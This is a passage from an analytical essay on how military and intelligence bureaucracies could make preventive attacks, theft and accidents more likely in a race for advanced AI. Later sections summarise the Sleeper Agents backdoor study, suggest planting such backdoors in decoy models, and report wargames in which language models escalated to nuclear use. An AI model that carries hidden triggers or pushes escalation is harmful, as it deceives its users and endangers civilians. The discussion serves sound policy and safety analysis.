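A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still concludes that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. This makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, can use it in the attack, and faces a weaker opponent, whereas a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has to attack a stronger opponent over a capability nobody has yet seen. The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1954, when American officers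 leaned toward war while their country's nuclear lead was shrinking. If this analysis is right, officers in the leading state need to be watched at least as closely as those in the state that is behind.

Clark concludes from the paper that officials who convince their leaders that AI will change the world may also make an attack more likely. Agencies will do much of the convincing, and they could come to believe their own exaggerations, which Van Evera calls "blowback". But a leader who hears that AI is important and that nobody knows when it will matter may well hesitate. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an English summary reposted under a Spanish title, makes the same point, that uncertainty about AGI can increase the pressure to act but also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

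### Mutual sabotage between states with one mind

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect far more preventive action than Burdette and Demelash do. They argue that the great powers will be restrained by a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They think sabotage is relatively easy, starting with hidden cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centers. They want governments to agree in advance on how such a conflict could escalate, and to build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

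"Superintelligence Strategy" compares mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to mutual assured destruction. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so it succeeds if nobody attacks and the threat is never carried out, whereas MAIM threatens a program that has not yet harmed anyone. Sagan's first requirement for stability was that neither state start a preventive war, but stability under MAIM depends on both being ready to take preventive action. MAIM is closer to Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the threat of preventive war stops a state from arming as long as its rival can see what it is doing.

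It is doubtful that rivals can see enough of each other's AI programs to judge when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which favors mutual restraint and resilience instead, argues that an attacker would face hundreds of targets, have unreliable intelligence, and lack a clear point at which an attack becomes justified. Unlike a nuclear test, which is a single event, a model's ability to help design the next model grows by degrees, so someone would have to decide when the rival had gone too far. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe states making this decision, but in practice an agency would write the assessment, and its habits would have the most influence when the evidence was unclear.

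Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to support the prediction of mutual sabotage. In his model of two competing actors, sabotage by both sides is the dominant equilibrium. Cooperation can become possible when he adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Because the model treats each state as a single actor, it cannot show what happens when one agency wants to sabotage and another wants to talk.

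Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also treat states as single actors, but they do this openly, as part of an argument against racing. They concern themselves with artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates of a race assume that ASI would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and conclude that the laggard would then have good reason to attack the leader's data centers and chip plants. They think it might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. (They call this attack preemptive, but it is preventive in the sense used here.)

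Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The laggard may not understand how important ASI is, it may not know about the project, or it may think it can win the race itself. They consider secrecy unlikely for a project of the necessary size. A laggard is also becoming less likely to overlook ASI's importance, partly because of what American developers say in public. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

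Katzke and Futerman reach the hopeful conclusion that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose a state values restraint by both sides at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the rival races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. A foreign ministry that puts this chance at 75 percent and an air staff that puts it at 50 percent would give opposite advice, although they want the same things. So even if Katzke and Futerman are right about what states want, organizational bias could still produce a race.

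In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more doubtful that a race would lead to preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a program, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China, both nuclear-armed, going to war over a rival's research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 and might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. They also think a race would make war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips.

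Disbelief is a poor long-term safeguard because it should fade as AI models improve. Rendall and his co-authors mostly write about states, but this part of their argument is about what policymakers believe, which the agencies advising them could influence. Those agencies' judgments could also matter because, as they observe, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two staffs could look at the same evidence and each conclude that its own side would win. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

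### Personnel, procedures and promises

The most serious treatment of organizations is in work on reassuring rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that researchers disagree greatly about the risk of preventive war, with Hendrycks et al. at the high end and Burdette et al. at the low end.

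One obstacle they describe is Fearon's commitment problem. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had a decisive advantage, then break its promise. Public promises would not help much, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking one made to a foreign adversary. The other obstacle is that a country's intentions can change. Theories of signaling usually assume that a state has a fixed character that it can reveal, but governments replace their personnel, and having great power may change what people want to do with it.

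Their suggested remedies therefore include changes inside the government to the choice of personnel, internal procedures for using AI, the handling of special access programs (the most secret category of government projects) and war powers. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how an AI model should behave. Their more speculative ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet.

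Patell and Guest think a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack, even without complete reassurance, because a rival will probably be unsure whether AI can give a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy others. The rival may also expect any American advantage to be temporary. Officers who already think war is inevitable are harder to reassure, since they can explain away any friendly gesture.

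Rivals may also treat a government and its country's companies as a single actor. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Chinese officials might therefore not believe an American official who truthfully says that the government does not control a developer.

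*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants considered how the United States should respond to the development of an AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. The participants were not all military officers, so the finding suggests that a belief in "better now than later" can weaken civilian checks regardless of who holds it. The exercises are only limited evidence of how procedures would hold up in a real government, where officials who ignore them could lose their careers.

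RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces a newer game called Breakwater, designed to find out when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival. The game also examines how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect players' willingness to take risks. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so the game is not yet evidence about how likely an attack is. A game like this can test Sagan's argument only if some players represent an air force or an intelligence service and others can overrule them, because having a whole team play "China" treats the state as a single actor.

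### What theft does to the motive

Most of these arguments suppose that a laggard must either build its own model or damage the leader's, but a laggard may also be able to steal the leader's model. One of Katzke and Futerman's exceptions was a rival that thinks it can win, and a state that expects to copy each new model has some reason to think it will at least not fall far behind. Rendall and his co-authors mention a similar view, that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

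The cost comparison gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Before any theft, the laggard expects a later war to cost it 100. Suppose the stolen model reduces this cost to 50 or 30. The officer in the next table combines two habits that the earlier table treated separately: he believes that q is 0.8, and he counts only the military cost of war now, 30. The civilian believes that q is 0.4 and counts the full cost, 70.

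| Cost of later war to the laggard | Officer: q × cost, against 30 | Civilian: q × cost, against 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no theft) | 80, strike | 40, wait |
| 50 | 40, strike | 20, wait |
| 30 | 24, wait | 12, wait |

An officer with both habits stops recommending a strike only when the cost of a later war falls below 37.5. An officer with just one would wait at 50, where the comparison is 40 for waiting against 70 for striking, or 20 against 30, depending on the habit. So a moderately useful theft would restrain a mildly biased staff, but a strongly biased one would need to believe that the stolen model had nearly closed the gap. Expecting a theft restrains officers less than a completed theft does. If a successful theft would lower the cost from 100 to 30, the officer with both habits would have to be about 90 percent sure of success before waiting looked better.

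Stealing a rival's models gives a lagging state less reason to attack, but the effect is smaller if that state is short of chips. It also lasts only while the state can keep stealing newer models, so the reason to attack returns if the developer improves its security and cuts off access. If the lagging state's intelligence service keeps the theft secret from the officers planning a strike, they could overestimate the case for attacking.

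A hacker inside a developer's network can steal model weights or sabotage the next training run, but sabotage risks discovery and the loss of the access needed for later theft. An intelligence service that values its access will probably argue for theft, while a military cyber force with orders to slow the rival may prefer sabotage.

Theft increases the victim's motive to attack. Suppose the leader expected a later war to cost it only 30, because its rival would be far behind, and then learns of a theft that raises the cost to 100. Before the theft, an officer in the leader's armed forces with the same two habits puts the expected cost of waiting at 24 and the cost of attacking now at 30, which favors waiting. After the theft, the expected cost of waiting rises to 80, which favors attacking. The theft can therefore alarm the leader's officers even though it calms the laggard's. Burdette and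 Demelash also consider this situation, in which a state is trying to keep its monopoly, relatively more dangerous.

The leader would want to strike before the thief used the copy, but a strike would be a poor way to undo the theft. Bombing the thief's data centers might reduce the leader's losses in a later war only from 100 to, say, 70, because the weights would survive. The leader would then lose 30 now and still expect to lose 0.8 × 70 = 56 later, for a total of 86, compared with 80 if it waits. An officer who works this out would wait, but one who assumes that the strike destroys the model along with the building would attack. Restricting the thief's chip supply would address the same problem without a war.

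The victim may also find out too late. Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test had ended the American monopoly. The British tried Fuchs, and Truman decided to press ahead with the hydrogen bomb, mainly because of the Soviet test. An early discovery would be more dangerous, because leaders might have only days to decide who was responsible and act. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* suggests this could go badly, though its games covered a different kind of crisis. Players facing a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure struggled to identify the attacker and respond in time.

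### Advice from the model itself

A government with a capable model may ask it whether to attack, and language models have seldom reduced tensions in wargames. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models in a game among eight fictional countries, and all five escalated unpredictably, in rare cases to nuclear use. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, nearly all of which included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. One model that had shown restraint in open-ended games escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because a transition period is a kind of deadline. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson ran a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and argue that nobody yet knows the source of this behavior. An agency can also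 train its own biases into a model. For *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise with members of Congress, the Center for Strategic and International Studies trained an agent to play Beijing using Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a similar AI adversary, which models a state's institutional influences as well as its goals. A planning staff that trained an adviser on its own doctrine and old war plans would probably get its own preferences back from a machine that seemed impartial. A developer's cautious training might temper the advice, but someone who steals the model can remove that caution with further training.

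## Offensive doctrine and the neglect of survivability

How much a rival gains by attacking an AI program depends partly on how well the program's owners have protected it. Sagan doubts that officers would build survivable forces on their own, partly because they prefer the offensive, and a force meant to strike first seems to need little protection.

### Why officers prefer to attack

The standard explanation of why militaries favor offense comes from the political scientist Barry Posen. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), he compared how France, Britain and Germany planned for war between 1918 and 1939, and argued that an offensive doctrine serves an armed force's own interests. Attacking gives it control over the time and place of fighting, an advantage Sagan also stressed. An attack also takes more equipment and more elaborate staff work than holding a line, which justifies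 a larger budget. Finally, fighting on foreign soil keeps the army away from its own politicians and civilians, who would interfere in a campaign fought at home.

*Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine* (Fay 2016) summarizes a later essay by Posen on why armed forces face more uncertainty than other bureaucracies. They rarely get to practice their main job realistically, and when they do it, another organization is trying to destroy them. They also depend on civilians who may cut their funds or interfere with their plans. A doctrine gives officers a common picture of the next war and shows politicians what fighting it will require. A defensive doctrine could do this as well, but an offensive one leaves more of the improvising to the enemy.

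Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) examines the French, German and Russian war plans of 1914, which all called for attack and all failed. In France, politicians who distrusted the professional army wanted to rely more on reservists. Officers believed that reservists could defend but not attack, so a doctrine of attack gave them an argument for keeping an army of long-serving soldiers.

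Van Evera thinks budgets explain much of the military's preference for offense. He cites a finding that in every year from the Second World War to 1971, the American military asked for 25 to 35 percent more money than the president and Congress thought adequate. In the 1950s the US Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet nuclear forces, which required a large arsenal, while the Army and Navy were content with a much smaller one. Service interest explains this split better than a general preference for attack, since the Air Force would have carried out the offensive.

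In the 1930s Britain's Royal Air Force favored bombers and resisted civilian demands for the fighters that later won the Battle of Britain, but the civilians prevailed. According to Van Evera, the air force's staff tried to shut down fighter production lines as late as May 1940. Posen concluded from such cases that balance-of-power theory, which expects states to respond to the strength of their rivals, explains doctrine better than organization theory does. The military's preference for attack seems to affect doctrine most when politicians aren't paying attention.

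### The French army between the wars

The political scientist Elizabeth Kier doubts that officers generally prefer the offensive. Her chapter in *The Culture of National Security* (1996) is about the French army, whose defensive doctrine and Maginot Line fortifications became notorious after Germany defeated France in 1940.

Kier shows that, contrary to the usual explanation, many French officers did not come out of the trenches of the First World War committed to defense. French war plans in the 1920s called for carrying the war into Germany and cutting the country in two. Generals argued for years over whether fortifications should guard the whole frontier or serve as bases for an attack. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies in 1918, thought that building a French "Wall of China" would invite defeat.

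In 1928 left-wing and republican French politicians cut conscription to one year. The change had little to do with Germany; they feared that long-serving soldiers would obey reactionary officers against the republic. The army opposed the cut, then concluded that it could only fight defensively, because its officers could not imagine short-service conscripts attacking. Kier argues that another army might have responded differently. Even a conservative who wanted longer service to teach obedience had admitted in parliament that a year was enough to learn to use a weapon.

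Porch argues in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* that France and Britain lost because they carried out their doctrines badly, not because of the doctrines themselves. This is an objection to Kier's account of the defeat, but it mostly doesn't affect her explanation of why the army chose to defend.

Kier's case shows that officers do not always prefer to attack, although much of the French high command did want an offensive doctrine until politicians took away the soldiers it thought an attack required. The pre-1914 French officers in Snyder's study also believed that only long-serving troops could attack, but they still had such troops, so the same belief led them to an offensive doctrine. To predict an agency's doctrine, we therefore need to know what its people think they are good at, as well as what would bring them money and independence.

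### How forces end up vulnerable

Waltz was confident that states would protect their warheads. Sagan pointed out that both superpowers built far more weapons than Waltz thought they needed, which Waltz blamed on "decades of fuzzy thinking". Sagan replied that if such thinking can produce too many weapons, it can also produce poorly protected ones, and he gave five reasons to expect this.

The simplest reason militaries neglect survivability is that concrete shelters and missile trains use up money officers would rather spend on missiles. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but for the next decade the officers in charge of its missiles asked for more missiles and did little to protect the ones they had, even after the Soviet Union made nuclear threats in 1969. The force started hiding missiles effectively, with camouflage and in caves, only in 1975, when Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's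 report on deception. Sagan admits that technical problems and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution also slowed China's missile program.

Survivable weapons may also require a service to do unfamiliar work. Missile submarines have been the most survivable part of the American nuclear force for decades, but the Navy's leaders did not want them. They worried that missiles would take money from ships, and thought the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, should pay for them. Even submariners were unenthusiastic, because they thought submarines were for sinking ships. The officers who wanted the Polaris missile needed the backing of the Killian Committee, a panel of civilian scientists advising President Eisenhower.

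Sagan next links the neglect of survivability to offensive doctrine. If officers expect to strike first, or to launch as soon as they get a warning, protecting the force seems wasteful. Suppose, for illustration, that a budget buys either 100 unprotected missiles or 50 protected ones, and that an enemy's first strike would destroy 90 percent of the unprotected missiles but only 20 percent of the protected ones. An officer who expects to fire first compares 100 missiles with 50, while one who expects to be hit first compares 10 surviving missiles with 40. An officer who cares only about the average number of missiles available will choose the unprotected force if he or she thinks the chance of firing first is higher than 37.5 percent. That choice makes firing first more tempting in a crisis, because waiting could mean losing 90 missiles.

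In the 1950s, Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to respond to a crisis by sending its bombers to bases near the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Air Force rules increased the danger by requiring each base's facilities to be built close together to save on pipes and roads. When RAND analysts criticized the plan, SAC officers resisted, fearing outside interference and embarrassment in front of Congress. The analysts then took their case to senior Air Force leaders, and SAC switched to basing its bombers in the United States and refueling them in flight.

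Sagan traces the plan to habits left over from the Second World War, when nobody was bombing American bomber bases. But Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC, may also have thought its bombers would take off before the enemy arrived. According to Robert Sprague, who was studying American defenses for Eisenhower in 1957, LeMay said that if he saw Soviet bombers preparing to attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Such a preemptive attack was not government policy.

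Routines can expose even a well-protected force. The Soviet government wanted to keep its 1962 missile deployment in Cuba secret, but its construction crews laid out the air-defense batteries in the same star pattern they used at home, and American analysts recognized it. Inside the Soviet Union, missile silos had triple fences, which helped protect the warheads from thieves and saboteurs, and access roads with unusually wide curves so that long missiles could get around them. Together, the fences and roads revealed the silos to American satellites. Egypt's air force made a similar mistake in June 1967. It kept fighters in the air at dawn, when it expected an Israeli attack, but always landed them at 7:30, and the Israelis attacked at 7:45.

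Finally, organizations tend to change only after a failure. In the early 1970s the crew of an American submarine, the USS Halibut, tapped a Soviet navy cable under the Sea of Okhotsk and learned where missile submarines were patrolling. The crew found the cable easily because a sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor there. The Soviets left much of the traffic unencrypted because they considered those waters safe. They kept using the cable until an American spy told them about the tap.

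These cases are better evidence of delay than of permanent neglect. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all eventually built forces that could survive an attack, and nobody attacked them in the meantime. In the American and Chinese cases, outsiders forced the change. So Sagan's argument is strongest for an organization that can keep outsiders from intervening, which a secret AI program would be well placed to do.

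### Weights, chips and power lines

The weights are the easiest part of an AI program to protect from destruction. The files are small enough for an agency to keep a copy in every province. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of destroying each site, keeping ten copies instead of one raises the chance that at least one survives from 50 to 99.9 percent.

Each additional copy of a model gives thieves another target. If each site has an independent 5 percent chance per year of a successful break-in, the chance of theft within a year rises from 5 percent with one copy to about 40 percent with ten. Encrypting the spare copies and storing the keys elsewhere would reduce this risk, but operators must decrypt a copy before running it. An army that expects to lose bases in a war will probably want many copies, while an intelligence service is more likely to keep few because its training and experience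 make it worry about theft.

There is reason to worry that a stolen model could be stolen again. In February 2024 someone leaked hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese contractor that hacked for government customers. If such a company stole a frontier model, a second thief might find the contractor much easier to rob than the developer.

Stolen weights could also be altered, and a thief would find this hard to detect. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a developer can train a model to write secure code when its instructions give the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they give it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A developer that expected theft could plant something similar in a decoy, and a rival with access to the thief's network could swap in an altered copy later. Beria's physicists could check stolen measurements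 by repeating them, but a thief who has only the weights cannot independently work out what they should be, and testing will probably miss a behavior that depends on an unknown trigger.

Large data centers are hard to replace and impossible to hide. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, which costs $32 billion to build and equip, takes about two years to build and needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle. An agency could put a few thousand chips in a tunnel, as China did with its missiles, but the power lines and cooling equipment would still have to reach the surface.

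Sagan's reasons suggest that an agency left to itself would neglect these parts. It would probably choose extra chips over spare transformers and a second site, because extra chips let more analysts or hackers use the model. Its hackers also did not join to guard a server room. If the agency expects to use the model mainly for attack, it may accept a data center that would last only a few days into a war.

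### Whether a secret program stays secret

An agency could reply that nobody will attack a program that nobody knows about. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) gives a reason to expect this attitude. He argues that states become more secretive when they believe attack has the advantage, because an enemy with better information can then do them more harm.

Big AI sites leave many signs that outsiders can detect. Epoch AI estimates their capacity from permits, what it knows about chip supplies, and satellite images of cooling equipment. Its *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that one Nebraska site has computing power equal to about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. DataCentreNews UK reports that the satellite company SatVu claims its thermal images can show activity by day or night at a resolution of 3.5 meters.

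This also works to some extent in China. Globaia's *Datacenter Buildout*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, with an estimated 213,000 H20 chips. Those chips have enough memory to hold about 19,000 copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. But such an estimate covers the building and its chips, and the site would look the same from above whether it ran a stolen model or Alibaba's own. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that even a data center's owner and user may be unclear.

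A modest program is harder to find. The chips needed to run one copy, 11 H20s, draw about 4.4 kilowatts, roughly what a household oven uses. The chips for 10,000 copies would need about 44 megawatts, or perhaps 90 with the rest of the servers and cooling. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that sites below 100 megawatts are less likely to be reported. A student paper published by AI Safety Fundamentals proposes concentrating detection on large training runs. That is a sensible way to find someone building a frontier model, but someone who steals a model doesn't need a training run.

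Purchases may reveal more about an AI program than buildings do. In January 2024 Reuters found public tender documents showing that Chinese military institutes and universities had bought small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers were apparently following ordinary purchasing rules, much as the Soviet crews in Cuba followed their usual layout for missile sites. A developer could also detect the theft of its model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase, then trying the phrase on any service that seems suspiciously good. This test would miss an agency that used the stolen model only on its own network.

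Secrecy therefore protects small programs fairly well but large ones badly. It also keeps out the kind of people who found Strategic Air Command's mistakes, so an agency that relies on secrecy may not discover a weakness in its defenses until a rival exploits it.

### How cyber agencies weigh attack against defense

When a cyber agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it has to choose between defense and attack. It can tell the maker, who will fix the flaw for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. An agency with a strong AI model may face this choice often, because such models can search code for flaws. Keeping a flaw secret could leave the agency's own data centers exposed, since they may run the same software.

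The United States decides whether to disclose or keep security flaws through a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules the White House published in 2017, officials from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security as well as the CIA and the NSA, weigh a flaw's value for spying against the harm it could do to Americans. This is close to the checks and balances Sagan wanted for the military. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review, but the remaining 9 percent could include the most dangerous ones. A flaw the NSA had kept was leaked in 2017, and other hackers reused it. According to a report released in early 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but the report did not include how many the government kept.

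In China, by contrast, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours since September 2021, and may not publish details before a fix is ready. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), found that the ministry's reporting system also passes flaws to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft has suggested that the rule helps explain a rise in Chinese hackers' use of unknown flaws. The rule can also speed up repairs, but there is no public sign that an outside agency argues for defense when the security ministry wants to keep a flaw secret. Companies have reason to comply. In 2021, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in the widely used Log4j software, which an Alibaba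 engineer had reported to the software's American maintainers.

In 2018, US Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", an explicit doctrine of taking the initiative by operating continuously in and around rivals' networks instead of waiting for them to attack. During that year's midterm elections, it cut off internet access at a Russian company that had spread propaganda to American voters. The doctrine has the attractions Posen described. It lets Cyber Command choose where it meets an opponent and requires more people and tools, and because the command acts abroad and in secret, few outsiders can follow what it does.

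Still, a preference for the initiative may be sound in this case. A defender has to protect every computer, while an attacker needs only one way in. Rivals would also attack American networks whatever Cyber Command did, so an agency that only defended might learn about their methods too late. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, leaves open whether AI tools for finding flaws will help attackers or defenders more. If they mainly help defenders, agencies that continue to favor attack will look more clearly biased.

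Spending is better evidence of bias, but civilians allocate it, and Cyber Command did not force them to favor offense over defense. In 2017 senior intelligence officials told Reuters that about 90 percent of federal spending on cyber programs went to offensive work, including spying. In July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Pacific. That year CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, lost about a third of its staff under the Trump administration.

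### Whether AI programs are already hardening

AI developers and governments have noticed the danger, so the neglect Sagan predicted may not last. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted more than 100 security measures to make its weights harder to steal, including limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had isolated some of its technology from the internet and restricted which employees could see it. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that month, called for high-security data centers for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

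Anthropic designed its safeguards to protect against most attackers, but not against states that target the company specifically with sophisticated methods, which are the attackers most likely to steal a frontier model. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND estimated that withstanding attacks by the most capable states was not yet feasible and would probably require help from national security agencies. OpenAI reportedly tightened its security rules after DeepSeek, which it accused of copying its models, released a strong competing model. This fits Sagan's point that organizations learn after a failure.

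Most of these measures also protect the weights, not the buildings. In a 2025 report, the consultancy Gladstone AI claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months or more. It withheld the details, so the figure is hard to check. The danger became clearer in March 2026, during the war with Iran, when, according to Amazon, drones hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, but a country whose chips were all in the damaged buildings would have had nowhere to move it.

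In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, a priority they presented as not yet adopted. Even if American companies do this, they have commercial reasons that a secret program lacks. When a cloud company's data center fails, the company hears from its customers within minutes, and its insurers and investors will ask about the next failure. An agency running a stolen model can't tell outsiders what it needs to protect.

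## Safety under military and intelligence control

An agency can protect its program well against attack and still cause a disaster itself. Sagan's last requirement for stable deterrence was that neither arsenal be prone to accidental or unauthorized use. Waltz thought new nuclear states would meet it because they "have every incentive" to take care of their weapons. He pointed out that every nuclear state had once had crude forces and had kept control of them.

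No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in eighty years, but that record is weak evidence of how low the risk was. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 in 1,000 each year, the world would have had a 92 percent chance of getting through eighty years without one. If it were 1 in 100, the chance would still have been 45 percent. The record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk, so it makes sense to look at how the organizations in charge behaved.

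### Why complex systems fail

Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve had closed, misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water.

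Perrow traced such accidents to interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand, and tight coupling, where steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex, but its mistakes unfold slowly enough to fix, while the staff of a tightly coupled assembly line can usually see what is going wrong. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however hard its staff try to prevent one. Operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but everyone must follow central orders at once when it is tightly coupled.

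In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear weapons and added the role of politics within organizations. Leaders of a large organization differ in whether they care most about safety or about output, the size of their unit or their next promotion. After an accident, leaders have an incentive to blame the operator, since this clears them and firing someone is cheaper than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this and avoid reporting mistakes, so the organization has less to learn from. Strong discipline and loyalty can make this worse, because people proud of their unit may dismiss critics or cover up its failures.

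Sagan also doubted that backup systems always help. Organizations sometimes add them to look active after an accident, or because a new system enlarges somebody's unit. Backups reduce risk a lot only if they fail independently. If three alarms are each wrong one time in 100 and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together one time in a million. Adding a 1-in-10,000 chance of an event that fools all three makes a joint failure about a hundred times more likely.

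### October 1962 and the bombers over Greenland

The Strategic Air Command had ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California when the Cuban missile crisis began. It secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of them, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. According to Sagan, nobody responsible considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.

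At the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without outside permission, a serious breach of the safety rules. An investigation followed, but someone altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not learn what the officers had done.

On October 28, the North American Air Defense Command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack. Officers discovered the mistake only after the expected explosion did not occur. In a similar error in 1979, training data entered the warning system, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that was not happening.

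The bomber flights over Thule, Greenland, are Sagan's best example of a backup that creates a new danger. SAC relied on a radar station there for early warning of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, SAC officers would need to know whether the Soviets had destroyed it or its communications had failed. The air defense command installed sensors to detect a nuclear explosion at the base. SAC also wanted its own source of information, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead. The bomber carried thermonuclear bombs because it was part of the force on airborne alert.

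If the bomber had crashed and one of its bombs had detonated, the radar would have gone silent, the sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion and the bomber would have stopped answering, all of which would have looked like a Soviet attack. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Civilians then canceled the airborne alert, yet SAC still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

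Sagan found little sign that the military had learned from the 1962 incidents. It did not change the procedures involved, and American commanders repeated many of the same risky operations during the alert of October 1973.

### Why new owners may do worse

Sagan gave five reasons to expect new nuclear states to have more accidents than the old ones had. Some lack the money and skilled organizations to design safe weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's planned bomb would have contained so much uranium that one inspector feared it could go off if it fell from a desk. Secrecy also raises the risk because it limits who can check on safety, prevents public debate, and rules out full-scale tests. South African engineers judged that their first device, which was untested, did not meet their safety standards.

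New nuclear rivals are often neighbors, so they have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real, while the superpowers had hours in the age of bombers. Fear of an attack on the leadership may persuade a ruler to let subordinates launch without asking. In 1990–91, Saddam Hussein gave officers of his Special Security Organization this authority for 25 missiles with biological warheads and for 50 chemical warheads. They could fire at Israel if they believed Baghdad had come under nuclear attack. On January 28, 1991, American bombs set off such a large explosion at an ammunition bunker near Basra that the Soviets and the Israelis asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon.

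Sagan's last reason is political unrest. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's nuclear weapons program, fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometers across the country. He knew the risk but thought the program needed a dramatic success to protect it from the radicals.

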